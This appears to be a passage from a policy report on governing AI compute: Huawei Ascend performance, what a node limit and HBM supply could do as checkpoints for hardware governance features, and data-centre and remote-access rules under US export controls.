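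Zuo, Lin and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the Chinese AI company SiliconFlow, measured the performance of Huawei's system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Data moved between servers less than 3 percent slower than within one. Running the DeepSeek-R1 model, each 910C generated 1,943 tokens (word fragments) per second, while DeepSeek's own H800s averaged 1,850 each. The H800's peak 8-bit speed is about a third higher, so the Huawei system used a larger share of its peak speed. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because Huawei's engineers tuned their system for a test and DeepSeek's figure is an average. The Huawei result also depended on allowing up to 50 milliseconds per token. With a limit of 15 milliseconds, it fell to 538 tokens per second.

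### What Huawei announced and what it sells

Huawei's newer systems have turned out much smaller than planned. Xu (2025), then Huawei's rotating chairman, announced two of them in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

| System | Announced in September 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips with 144 GB of memory each | on sale with up to 1,024 chips and 96 GB each |
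| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips | announced again with 4,096 chips, not yet on sale |

Xu expected the Atlas 950 to have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's NVL144 system, planned for late 2026. By that estimate, the 1,024-chip version would have about 80 percent of the Nvidia system's computing power, even with seven times as many chips by Xu's count. Huawei may still sell the larger version, and customers can join several supernodes over slower links.

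Huawei's product page for the Atlas 950 lists a 16-bit speed of 31.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and a power draw of about 100 kilowatts for each 64-chip cabinet. That is 3.2 watts per trillion operations per second, compared with 1.9 for CloudMatrix. The new cabinet uses less power per unit of memory bandwidth, at about 390 watts per terabyte per second compared with 455. The 100 kilowatts may be a maximum, so the newer system could be more efficient in practice than these figures suggest. But the figures are not evidence that Huawei has closed the gap with Nvidia.

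Huawei's cloud business began renting out Ascend 950 clusters to customers in China on 30 September and to overseas customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Foreign companies can therefore use accelerators that a mandate would miss, and they don't have to import any. Huawei says the service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. These are design goals, and Huawei hasn't published test results for them.

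The claims about utilisation are weaker still. Huawei's conference report gives a simulated 2.75-fold improvement for a 100,000-chip cluster of supernodes over one of eight-chip servers. Another executive at the same event gave an increase from 20 to 35 percent, or 1.75-fold, as 李 (2026) reports in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. The two figures may refer to different comparisons, but neither is a published measurement from a working cluster.

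### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei's own models provide the clearest evidence that Ascends can handle large training runs. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu team, describes a model with 135 billion parameters, trained on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascends. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the run needed roughly

$$6 \times (135 \times 10^9) \times (13.2 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

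operations. That is slightly above the EU AI Act's threshold of $10^{25}$. An inspector who relied on usage meters in certified chips would have missed the whole run.

The team had to change the model's design to prevent loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's error that can ruin a training run. Huawei trained a second model, with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 percent utilisation for it. Meta achieved about 40 percent with Llama 3 on H100s, but the two models differ enough that the chips don't explain the whole gap.

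Other developers have had a harder time. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a successor to R1 on Ascends in 2025, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training. Ant Group's Ling team trained a model of about 300 billion parameters on a mixture of cheaper accelerators, not necessarily all Chinese. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the team's paper, reports loss spikes and runs in which the error grew instead of shrinking. Small differences in how the chips rounded numbers also built up when the team moved a run from one type of chip to another.

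Even running a finished model can take a lot of programming. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes how engineers got two large models running on 16 Ascend 910 cards. To do so, they wrote twelve patches, switched off several features meant to speed up the system, and added software to cope with recurring hardware faults. They concluded that the hardware was capable but that the engineering work was the main burden.

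The chips should become easier to program as more people use them. Huawei says developers have trained more than 40 models from scratch on Ascends, and that outsiders now make up 61 percent of the developers working on its chip software. The model count would be more informative with the size of each model. Still, programming difficulty is a poor long-term safeguard, because a patch that one team writes can help every later user.

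### Proposals for older nodes

Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, has made the best-known proposal for using older nodes. Wei would stack 14-nanometre logic dies on 18-nanometre DRAM, which is ordinary computer memory. Hybrid bonding would join the two by pressing their copper contacts together without solder. This allows far more connections than a normal package and shortens the distance data travels, which saves time and energy. According to TrendForce (2025), Wei argues that the result could approach Nvidia's 4-nanometre chips and that Chinese companies could supply everything it needs.

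The claimed performance is 120 trillion operations per second at about 60 watts, or 2 trillion per second per watt. Wei didn't give the bit length of these operations. An H100 at its rated 700 watts performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, or 2.8 trillion 8-bit ones, so Wei's chip would be more efficient if its figure is for 16-bit operations and less efficient if it is for 8-bit.

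The 16-bit reading is hard to believe. Nvidia's V100, made on a 12-nanometre process, performs about 0.4 trillion operations per second per watt. Stacking reduces the energy needed to move data, but the arithmetic circuits would still be made at 14 nanometres. Heat is also a problem, because DRAM loses its contents faster when it is hot and this design puts it against a working processor. Tom's Hardware found no evidence that anyone had built such a chip or that China had the technology to do so.

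Wei has also proposed using this approach to build a supercomputer that performs $10^{21}$ operations per second, according to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. At 120 trillion operations per second per chip, it would need 8.3 million chips drawing 500 megawatts, excluding servers, networks and cooling.

Computing in memory goes further by doing some of the arithmetic inside the memory. Samsung has made HBM with simple arithmetic circuits, and Chinese laboratories have made small test chips, but these are a long way from a system that trains large language models. Interest in China is strong. Ma reports that the idea was prominent at a Beijing conference in September 2026, but also quotes the economist Liu Gang's warning that a new architecture isn't enough if manufacturing can't keep up.

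A third approach is to join many small dies in one large package. Small dies have higher yields, and the short links between them waste less energy than cables. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences have built a 256-core processor from 16 dies on a 22-nanometre process and described a version with 100 dies. Because the processor is general-purpose, it shows that the assembly method works but gives little idea of how an AI accelerator built this way would perform.

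Huawei also hopes to get more from its existing manufacturing processes. In May 2026, it announced LogicFolding, an architecture meant to reduce the time signals take to travel instead of relying on smaller transistors. Fortune (2026) notes that if Huawei could mass-produce chips equivalent to 1.4 nanometres, which is so far only a plan, it would overturn the industry's belief that such chips need EUV machines.

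### How many older chips match 10,000 H100s

Existing chips are a better basis for judging older nodes than these proposals. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so 10,000 of them perform $9.9 \times 10^{18}$. If an older chip performs $R$ operations per second, the number needed to match them is

$$N = \frac{9.9 \times 10^{18}}{R}.$$

A V100 performs 125 trillion, which gives 79,200 chips.

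For power, NVIDIA's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s. This is 1.275 kilowatts per chip, or 1.82 times the chip's own 700 watts. Applying the same ratio to the V100's 300 watts, a figure from TechInsights' *It's Getting Hot In Here*, gives

$$79{,}200 \times 0.3\ \text{kW} \times 1.82 \approx 43\ \text{MW}.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other chips and uses the system figures above for Huawei's.

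| Chip | Process | Chips needed | Power (MW) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| H100 | TSMC, 4 nm | 10,000 | 13 |
| Ascend 950DT | SMIC N+3 | 20,400 | 32 |
| Ascend 910C | TSMC or SMIC, 7 nm | 12,700 | 18 |
| A100 | TSMC, 7 nm | 31,700 | 23 |
| V100 | TSMC, 12 nm | 79,200 | 43 |
| Hypothetical V100-style chip | 28 nm | 158,000 | 77 |

The last row is a rough extrapolation that assumes half the V100's transistor density, about what Nvidia's large 28-nanometre chips had. It also assumes power per transistor improved by 25 percent at each of the two steps from 28 nanometres, which is the middle of the range foundries claim, according to TechInsights. The table leaves out cooling, and only the CloudMatrix figure clearly includes the whole network.

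All these numbers are based on equal utilisation. At 30 percent instead of 40, the 910C cluster would need about 17,000 chips and 25 megawatts. Utilisation would probably fall further in the V100 cluster. If its chips failed as often as Meta's H100s, the cluster would stop every 38 minutes, and even with Huawei's ten-minute recovery it would spend more than a fifth of its time restarting.

The cost of electricity alone wouldn't deter a determined buyer. The V100s would draw about 30 megawatts more than the H100s. At $56 per megawatt-hour, the price Tom's Hardware gives for some regions of China, the extra power would cost $15 million a year. Buying 10,000 H100s costs well over $200 million.

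Wafers are not scarce either. If half the dies on each wafer worked, 79,200 V100-sized chips would take about 2,600 wafers. SMIC could process that many in a few days, based on the lower estimate of its capacity at 22 nanometres and below, though not all of its production lines in that range are set up for this kind of chip. Memory, packaging, network equipment and thousands of extra servers would be harder to obtain.

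### Where a mandate could stop

A node limit matters only for certified foundries, because SMIC would be outside the mandate at every node. The limit determines which chips a buyer could lawfully order without the feature from TSMC, Samsung or another certified company.

Ending coverage at 7 nanometres would be risky. Almost all current accelerators for large-scale training would still be covered, but a buyer could order unequipped 12-nanometre chips. Matching 10,000 H100s with V100s, which are 12-nanometre chips from 2017, would take eight times as many chips and a little over three times the power. A government could afford this, and a new 12-nanometre design would probably do better than the V100.

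If a mandate covered all chips made at 16 nanometres and below, the main alternative would be 28 nanometres. Matching 100,000 H100s with 28-nanometre chips would take about 1.6 million chips and 770 megawatts, roughly the output of a large power station, so the site would be hard to hide. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule already uses the 16-nanometre threshold. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote in an August letter that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed the rule since it took effect. This suggests a mandate could use the same threshold without requiring foundries to learn a new test.

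The limit should still be open to revision. Wei's proposed chip would fall inside it, but a similar efficiency gain at 28 nanometres would make the exempt nodes much more useful. Certified foundries could watch for this with little effort by reporting large orders for 28-nanometre logic dies that a customer plans to stack on memory.

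## High-bandwidth memory as a second checkpoint

SMIC can make a logic die without accepting a mandate, but it doesn't make HBM. Huawei has to get HBM from a memory company, and nearly all HBM comes from two firms in South Korea and one in the United States. If those three sold HBM only for accelerators that carry a governance feature, a chip from an uncertified foundry would still have to pass a check.

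### Why accelerators need HBM

Suppose an H100 runs a language model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in one byte. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read the whole model from memory and perform about two operations per parameter. Reading takes

$$\frac{70 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 21\ \text{milliseconds},$$

while the arithmetic takes about 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. The arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators get round this by serving hundreds of users at once, so that one reading of the model does for all of them, but each user's conversation also takes up memory. An accelerator therefore needs memory that is both large and fast. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half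 the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

To make HBM, a company etches vertical holes through finished DRAM dies, fills them with copper and grinds the wafers down to a few hundredths of a millimetre. It then stacks eight or more dies on a base die, which passes data to and from the accelerator. A single bad layer can ruin the stack, so small losses at each layer compound, as they do in packaging. If 96 percent of layers succeed, 72 percent of eight-layer stacks work, but if 84 percent succeed, only 25 percent of stacks work.

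SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron already dominated ordinary DRAM, which takes years of practice and very expensive factories to make well, and they learned to stack it themselves. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives their shares of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50, 33 and 18 percent (they total 101 because of rounding). These are a research firm's estimates, but all three companies publish accounts, so the overall picture is reliable. China's largest DRAM maker, CXMT, had 10 percent of the market for ordinary DRAM but almost none of the market for HBM.

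### Selling memory on condition

Under such a scheme, a designer would first show that its accelerator had an approved feature. The memory maker would then ship the stacks to a certified packager, which would record the accelerator each one went into. The HBM standard already gives every stack a readable serial number, so the records could identify individual stacks. If a packager received 800,000 stacks and shipped 93,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, it would have to account for the other 56,000 stacks, enough for 7,000 more accelerators, as scrap or stock.

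The memory maker could also put the feature in the memory. All data between the stack and the accelerator goes through the base die, and base dies are starting to take on more functions. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is developing custom base dies that handle part of the memory control. A base die could count the bytes that pass through it, or stop working without a licence, and Huawei would not have to add anything to its logic die. This is speculative, and a count of bytes is only a rough guide to the number of operations, but it is one of the few ways to get a feature into a chip whose designer won't help.

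Memory companies already have some experience with conditional sales. According to CSIS, US rules let them sell older HBM in China only directly to the company that will use it, and that company can't put it in AI chips. The law firm Thompson Hine describes a licence exception for certain HBM going to American-owned and some allied-owned companies in restricted countries. Sellers therefore have to know who the buyer is and what the memory is for. A mandate would also require them to check the finished package.

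### The December 2024 rule

For the faster kinds of HBM, the US government chose a ban. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on 2 December 2024, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with the HBM controls. The rule measures memory by its bandwidth density:

$$\text{bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{gigabytes per second}}{\text{area of the stack in mm}^2}$$

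The limit is 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical HBM2 stack moves 256 gigabytes per second and covers 92 square millimetres, which gives 2.8. An HBM2E stack moves about 460 gigabytes per second and covers 110 square millimetres, which gives 4.2. The rule therefore restricts HBM2E and later versions, including HBM3, HBM3E and HBM4.

Sellers need a licence to supply high-bandwidth memory to anyone in China, or to a Chinese-owned company anywhere, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The rule applies to the South Korean makers because they use American equipment.

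Stan (2026), in *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*, explains that once a packager has attached memory to a processor, US rules judge the package by the processor and not by the memory. The control on the memory therefore ends at the packaging plant. The rule makes sense for an ordinary product, since the buyer mainly wants the accelerator, but a conditional-sale scheme should follow each stack into the finished package and apply to the package whatever the processor's speed.

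The month between announcement and enforcement seriously weakened the control. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*, written just after the announcement, predicted a "furious rush" and said that Huawei and others had reportedly been stockpiling since early 2024. Patel and colleagues later estimated that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China in that month alone, out of a total of 11.4 million from Samsung and 13 million from all suppliers. These quantities are less certain than the legal rules because they come from one research firm's tracking of the supply chain, and the exact figure could be well off. A large rush is still easy to believe, because Samsung had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator makers and the sales were legal until the deadline.

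A mandate that gave the industry long notice would probably cause the same rush, so it would be better to apply the condition from the day it is announced.

### How many accelerators a stock of memory allows

If a designer has $S$ stacks of $G$ gigabytes each, puts $M$ gigabytes in each accelerator, and a share $y$ of its packages work, it can make

$$N = \frac{S \times G \times y}{M}$$

accelerators. The 13 million stacks held about 16 gigabytes each, or 208 million gigabytes in total. An Ascend 910C needs 128 gigabytes, so the stock was enough for about 1.6 million of them if every package worked, or 1.3 million at a packaging yield of 80 percent.

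Epoch AI uses this method to estimate how much memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026. It assumes that Huawei got 166 million gigabytes, or 80 percent of the stock. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 (about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs) would have used 122 million gigabytes at the same packaging yield. The remainder would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

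That result depends heavily on Huawei's share of the stock. With 70 percent instead of 80, Huawei would have had enough left for only 150,000 chips, and with 90 percent, enough for 410,000. Epoch AI's forecast of 430,000 910Cs for 2026 includes 150,000 that depend on an estimate of illegally acquired memory, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

The same amount of memory supports very different amounts of computing power in different chips. The table assumes 100 million gigabytes of HBM and a packaging yield of 80 percent. The 288-gigabyte figure for the 960DT comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти выйдут в начале 2027* (2026).

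| Chip | Memory per chip (GB) | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ascend 910C | 128 | 625,000 | 500,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 96 | 833,000 | 420,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 144 | 556,000 | 280,000 |
| Ascend 960DT | 288 | 278,000 | 280,000 |

Huawei's newer chips need more memory for each unit of computing power, so the shortage will get worse as Huawei follows its road map, unless supply grows faster. (The stacks aren't interchangeable either. The 950DT needs faster memory than the HBM2E in the stockpile, which is why Epoch AI assigns the old stock to the 910C.)

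### The shortage in late 2026

Huawei has told some customers that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to an investigation by The Information that Stan summarises. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of an HBM3E unit had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. If a unit is one stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, a 960DT would need eight to twelve, costing $32,000 to $48,000. That is well above the $20,000 Epoch AI assumes for a complete 950DT.

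This evidence is weak on its own. The price comes from one unnamed broker, Stan's outlet did not verify the report, and Samsung and SK Hynix say they follow the export rules. Few customers would buy many chips at such a price, so it may apply only to small lots. There is better evidence that prices are high. Two people told Reuters that memory bought outside the usual channels can cost several times more, and Reuters also reported that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 percent. Foreign HBM apparently still reaches Chinese companies in breach of the rules, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how much.

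The prices don't isolate the effect of the US rule, because HBM is scarce everywhere. Epoch AI notes that even Nvidia is reducing the memory planned for its flagship chip next year. The shortage makes a checkpoint easier to maintain for now, since a memory maker that refuses a Chinese order can easily sell the same stacks to someone else. In a glut, Samsung would again have the motive it had in December 2024.

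### CXMT's progress

CXMT is the most obvious replacement for the three foreign suppliers. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. By late October, it had sent samples to several Chinese designers and expected to start limited production within two months, according to Reuters. Two anonymous sources said only 20 to 30 percent of its output met the specification, compared with about 70 percent at SK Hynix. CXMT did not comment, so these yields are best taken as rough values. In tests, the memory performed more like HBM3, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

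A standard wafer has room for about 500 HBM dies, enough for roughly 62 eight-layer stacks. If the reported yields apply to finished stacks, a 25 percent yield gives about 16 working stacks, enough for four of the smaller 950DTs before packaging losses. SK Hynix's yield would give 44 stacks, enough for eleven 950DTs. CXMT could therefore almost triple its output by matching that yield, without installing more capacity.

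CXMT is also adding capacity. In SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses, CXMT's HBM production rises from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 100,000 a month at the end of 2028. Epoch AI calculates that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs in 2026. Patel and colleagues had forecast 2 million CXMT stacks for the year. Both forecasts now look too high. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) found that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as late as 25 November. *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests that CXMT could reach mass production in 2027.

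Export controls have slowed this work less than they might have. The December 2024 package added XMC to the Entity List but left out CXMT, and Rhodium Group attributes the omission partly to CXMT's importance as a customer of Western toolmakers. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, can still buy equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers, and can use older bonding machines, though more slowly. JCET and Tongfu are also building capacity to stack CXMT's dies. To make the checkpoint last, a government would have to restrict equipment for all these companies, not only CXMT.

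### Huawei's own memory

In September 2025, Huawei announced two kinds of memory it had designed for the Ascend 950. HiBL 1.0 is the cheaper one, used in the 950PR, and HiZQ 2.0 gives the 950DT up to 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second. Huawei hasn't named the company that makes the DRAM inside them, as Downing points out. If the 960DT will depend on Samsung and SK Hynix, Huawei's suppliers can't yet make enough HiZQ or anything better.

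Huawei is also due to present a custom HBM design in February 2027 at ISSCC, a leading chip-design conference, according to the provisional programme reported in すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). The design has 4,096 data lines in 64 channels, twice as many of each as the HBM4 standard. It could therefore match HBM4's speed with each line running at half the rate, which should be easier for a manufacturer with weaker technology.

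The stack consists of five wafers, joined by hybrid bonding before they are cut into dies. Epoch AI lists the bonding machines among the tools that US controls don't cover. However, a manufacturer that bonds whole wafers can't discard the bad dies before stacking. If 90 percent of the dies on each wafer work, only 59 percent of the stacks will have five good dies, and at 80 percent the share falls to 33 percent. A conference paper is good evidence that Huawei's engineers have a working design, but not that a factory can make millions of the stacks.

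### Accelerators without HBM

The 950PR may already have avoided the checkpoint. Epoch AI thinks the chip's memory is closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. The evidence is a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies to be HBM, and a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes per second. This isn't conclusive, but it fits well with the fact that Huawei could start mass production in early 2026, when Chinese HBM was extremely scarce.

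At that speed, reading the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take 44 milliseconds instead of 21. Huawei therefore aims the chip at the first stage of inference, in which the model processes the user's whole prompt at once and does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. The 950DT, which uses scarcer memory, can then generate the answer. Patel and colleagues consider slower memory unsuitable for leading models at scale. They are probably right about a system built only from such chips, but less likely to be right about one that uses them only for the first stage.

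Other designs keep the model in memory on the logic die. Groq, an American company, sold an accelerator with 230 megabytes of very fast on-die memory and no HBM. Holding the same model would take more than 300 of these chips, which makes this an expensive way to avoid HBM. But Groq's chip was made on a 14-nanometre process that SMIC could roughly match.

The next table divides Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the memory.

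| Memory | Accelerators | H100-equivalents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Not HBM | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained before 2026 | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Even if the forecast is too high, its proportions show that a rule on new HBM sales, had it begun in January 2026, could have affected only the last row, which is less than 5 percent of the computing power. The rule would have added little even there, because those sales were already illegal.

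### Why the condition has to be an offer

A conditional sale can do more than that only if it gives Huawei something the company can't get now. Legal HBM would be a strong inducement. Patel and colleagues report that during trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC.

The drawback for the United States would be a much larger Chinese supply of accelerators. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese companies can make 1 million H100-equivalents a year without foreign memory, none of them with the feature, and that legal HBM lets them make another 2 million, all with it. Coverage of Chinese production rises from zero to 67 percent, but the same 1 million H100-equivalents remain uncovered, and China has three times as much new computing power. That would be a clear failure for export control. It might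 be acceptable under a treaty, but only if the number of uncovered accelerators also fell.

The memory makers could address this by supplying only designers that put the feature in every accelerator they sell, including those without HBM. Huawei would then have to include it in the 950PR to get memory for the 960DT. It might refuse and wait for CXMT, and waiting will become more attractive as CXMT's yields improve.

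### How long it would last

The checkpoint works as long as Chinese foundries can make more logic dies than Chinese memory companies can supply with HBM. Based on production estimates for SMIC and Huawei, memory should remain the tighter limit on output of HBM-based chips for at least two more years.

By 2030, the two limits may be close together. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year in an optimistic scenario in which Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM. SMIC's goal for 2030 implies about 19 million. Epoch AI calls its calculation very rough, and another forecast it cites, of 1.4 million wafers a month, would reduce the result to between 8 and 13 million.

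A reasonable guess is that control over foreign HBM will provide strong leverage through 2028 but lose most of its effect by about 2030. If a mandate required a hardware feature that took four years to develop, the top of Petrie and Aarne's range, the feature would arrive when Huawei had little need for foreign memory. Firmware or a board-level device could be ready while the memory makers still had influence.

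The clearest sign of failure would be a teardown that found Chinese DRAM dies in 960DTs from several large shipments. One sample would not be enough, since CXMT can already make small quantities. A yield above 50 percent at CXMT would be an earlier warning, though outsiders would probably learn of it from anonymous sources again. If the price in Shenzhen fell towards the world price while the US ban stayed in place, Chinese buyers would probably have found another supply, from CXMT or illegal imports.

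None of these signs would reveal a move away from HBM. To detect that, analysts would have to watch how customers use the 950PR. The checkpoint could fail even while HBM remained scarce if a Chinese developer trained a leading model mainly on such chips, or if Huawei added more of them to its road map, which currently shows none after the 950 generation.

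## Rules that bar unequipped accelerators from data centres

A memory maker can refuse to supply an uncertified packager, but that doesn't affect accelerators that use Chinese memory. A government could still forbid data centres to run any accelerator without a working governance feature, whoever made it, and hold the operator responsible.

### What the rule adds to a factory mandate

Malaysia has no influence over SMIC, but it can bar a data centre in Johor from running Ascend accelerators. The same rule would apply to an Nvidia chip whose owner had disabled its feature, to a chip made from a stolen design, and to any chip sold before the mandate began. Owners of those older chips would have to install firmware or a board-level device, or stop using them.

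The rule can also set a limit per cluster, which a factory can't do. It could exempt one gaming GPU in a bedroom but cover 48 of them in a server room.

However, barring a chip doesn't put a feature in it. Suppose a country has 100,000 H100-equivalents, of which 20,000 are unequipped, and it bans them. Operators retrofit half of the 20,000 and sell the rest abroad. The country's coverage rises from 80 to 100 percent, but the world has only 10,000 more H100-equivalents with a feature. (These numbers are invented.)

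### How a government could enforce it

The simplest method is a licence to operate. The United States has already used licensing to influence how data centres abroad are run. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres in certain countries apply for approval in advance. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, an operator that met strict security requirements could then receive chips under a general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment. In January 2026, BIS set conditions for chip sales to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, these cover the buyer's physical security and its checks on remote users, and require a laboratory in the United States to test a sample of each batch. The laboratory could also test for a governance feature.

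Customs officers could compare the serial numbers of imported accelerators with a register of equipped chips. This wouldn't help in a country that makes its own accelerators, and smugglers already get large numbers of chips past customs. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a newsletter's summary of data from the firm SemiAnalysis, reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China.

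Insurance is a less direct method, and no government appears to have tried it with AI chips. Lenders usually want a large data centre to have insurance, so insurers could demand proof that its chips carry the feature. The nearest precedent is the price cap on Russian oil. Since December 2022, the G7 countries have let their companies insure tankers carrying Russian crude only if the buyer pays no more than a set price. Russia responded by moving much of its oil on old tankers with obscure insurers. A state-owned data centre could avoid the insurers' requirement even more easily, because its government can cover its losses.

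A power company could ask for the same proof before connecting a large site to the grid. That would catch an operator who needs the grid, but not one who installs gas turbines. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that off-grid generation also defeats attempts to find data centres from their electricity use, and that policies encouraging data centres to supply their own power could make off-grid generation look normal.

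All these methods eventually depend on inspections. An inspector could send each accelerator a random number and check its signed reply against the register, since a chip without the feature has no registered key to sign with. Chips the operator didn't declare are harder to find, but a power meter helps. Suppose a site declares 8,000 H100s, whose servers draw about 10 megawatts. If the site draws 15 megawatts and cooling accounts for 2 of them, 3 megawatts are unexplained, enough for about 2,400 more H100s.

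### Rules that exclude equipment by origin

The removal of Huawei equipment from American telephone networks shows how long it can take to replace hardware that is already in use. In November 2019, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, voted to stop carriers from spending its main subsidy on equipment from Huawei and another Chinese company, ZTE. A law of March 2020 created a programme to pay smaller carriers to remove the equipment they already had. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but eligible claims came to $4.98 billion, so the FCC could at first cover only about 40 percent of each carrier's approved costs. Congress didn't provide the missing $3.08 billion until December 2024. These carriers were few, their sites were known, and most wanted to comply. None of this might be true of the owners of unequipped accelerators, although a retrofit should be cheaper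 than replacing a network.

The US guidance on Ascend chips was broader, at least as written. In May 2025, BIS warned that Huawei had probably developed or produced the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in breach of US export rules, so anyone who bought, financed or used one without permission might also be in breach. BIS first announced that using the chips "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but soon removed those words. China's Commerce Ministry threatened legal action against anyone who helped carry out the guidance.

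That month, a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system based on Huawei's Ascend chips, then withdrew the remarks a day later. American pressure is a likely reason, but Malaysia didn't confirm it. The guidance has not completely closed the foreign market, since Huawei's cloud business began renting Ascend 950 clusters to overseas customers in November 2026. Relying on export law is also awkward because whether a user commits an offence depends on how somebody else made the chip. A rule requiring the governance feature would be easier to defend, because it would apply to Nvidia and Huawei alike.

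China has the closest thing to a ban on installing certain accelerators in data centres. Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), a Reuters report, describes guidance that new projects with any state funding must use only Chinese AI chips. Regulators told operators of sites less than 30 percent complete to remove any foreign chips they had installed and cancel plans to buy more. PC Gamer's *China reportedly set to ban foreign-made AI chips from state-funded data centers* adds that operators had been instructed since August to buy at least half their chips from Chinese companies.

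The directive's effect is uncertain. Data-centre projects had received $100 billion in state funding since 2021, but PC Gamer notes that nobody had said how many would be affected. Beijing hadn't published the directive, according to Tom's Hardware. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), a trade-policy database entry, lists the directive as in force but relies on the press reports, so the entry doesn't confirm them. TrendForce forecasts a fall in foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market, which is consistent with a working ban, but US export controls would also lower that share.

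Beijing has since drafted a larger five-year plan for a national data-centre network built with 80 percent Chinese technology, according to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026). James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, expects limited chip production to hinder the plan.

The Chinese guidance suggests that a government can impose such a rule quickly when it is paying for the data centres. The guidance is also easier to enforce than a mandate would be, because an inspector can tell who made a chip from its markings but has to test whether a feature works. However, it reduces coverage, which a mandate's supporters want to increase, because it replaces chips that might carry a feature with chips that almost certainly won't.

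### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Before November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could legally rent one in Malaysia. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export and confirmed this in 2014. The new rule narrows that exemption by controlling what a data centre does with its chips.

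An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. In H100s, that is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 758,$$

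which would draw about 1 megawatt.

Several details of the rule would be useful in a mandate. The threshold applies to the total across linked data centres, which share work and data as one system, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two buildings. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it receives the chips. It still covers chips put into a foreign-made server, however small their share of the server's value.

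Data centres that were already supplying this much computing power must get a licence by 17 February 2027 or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no inspectors in most of these buildings, so its main threat is to cut off their access to the next generation of chips. BIS also says it may act against countries that tolerate evasion, for instance by restricting their exports to the United States.

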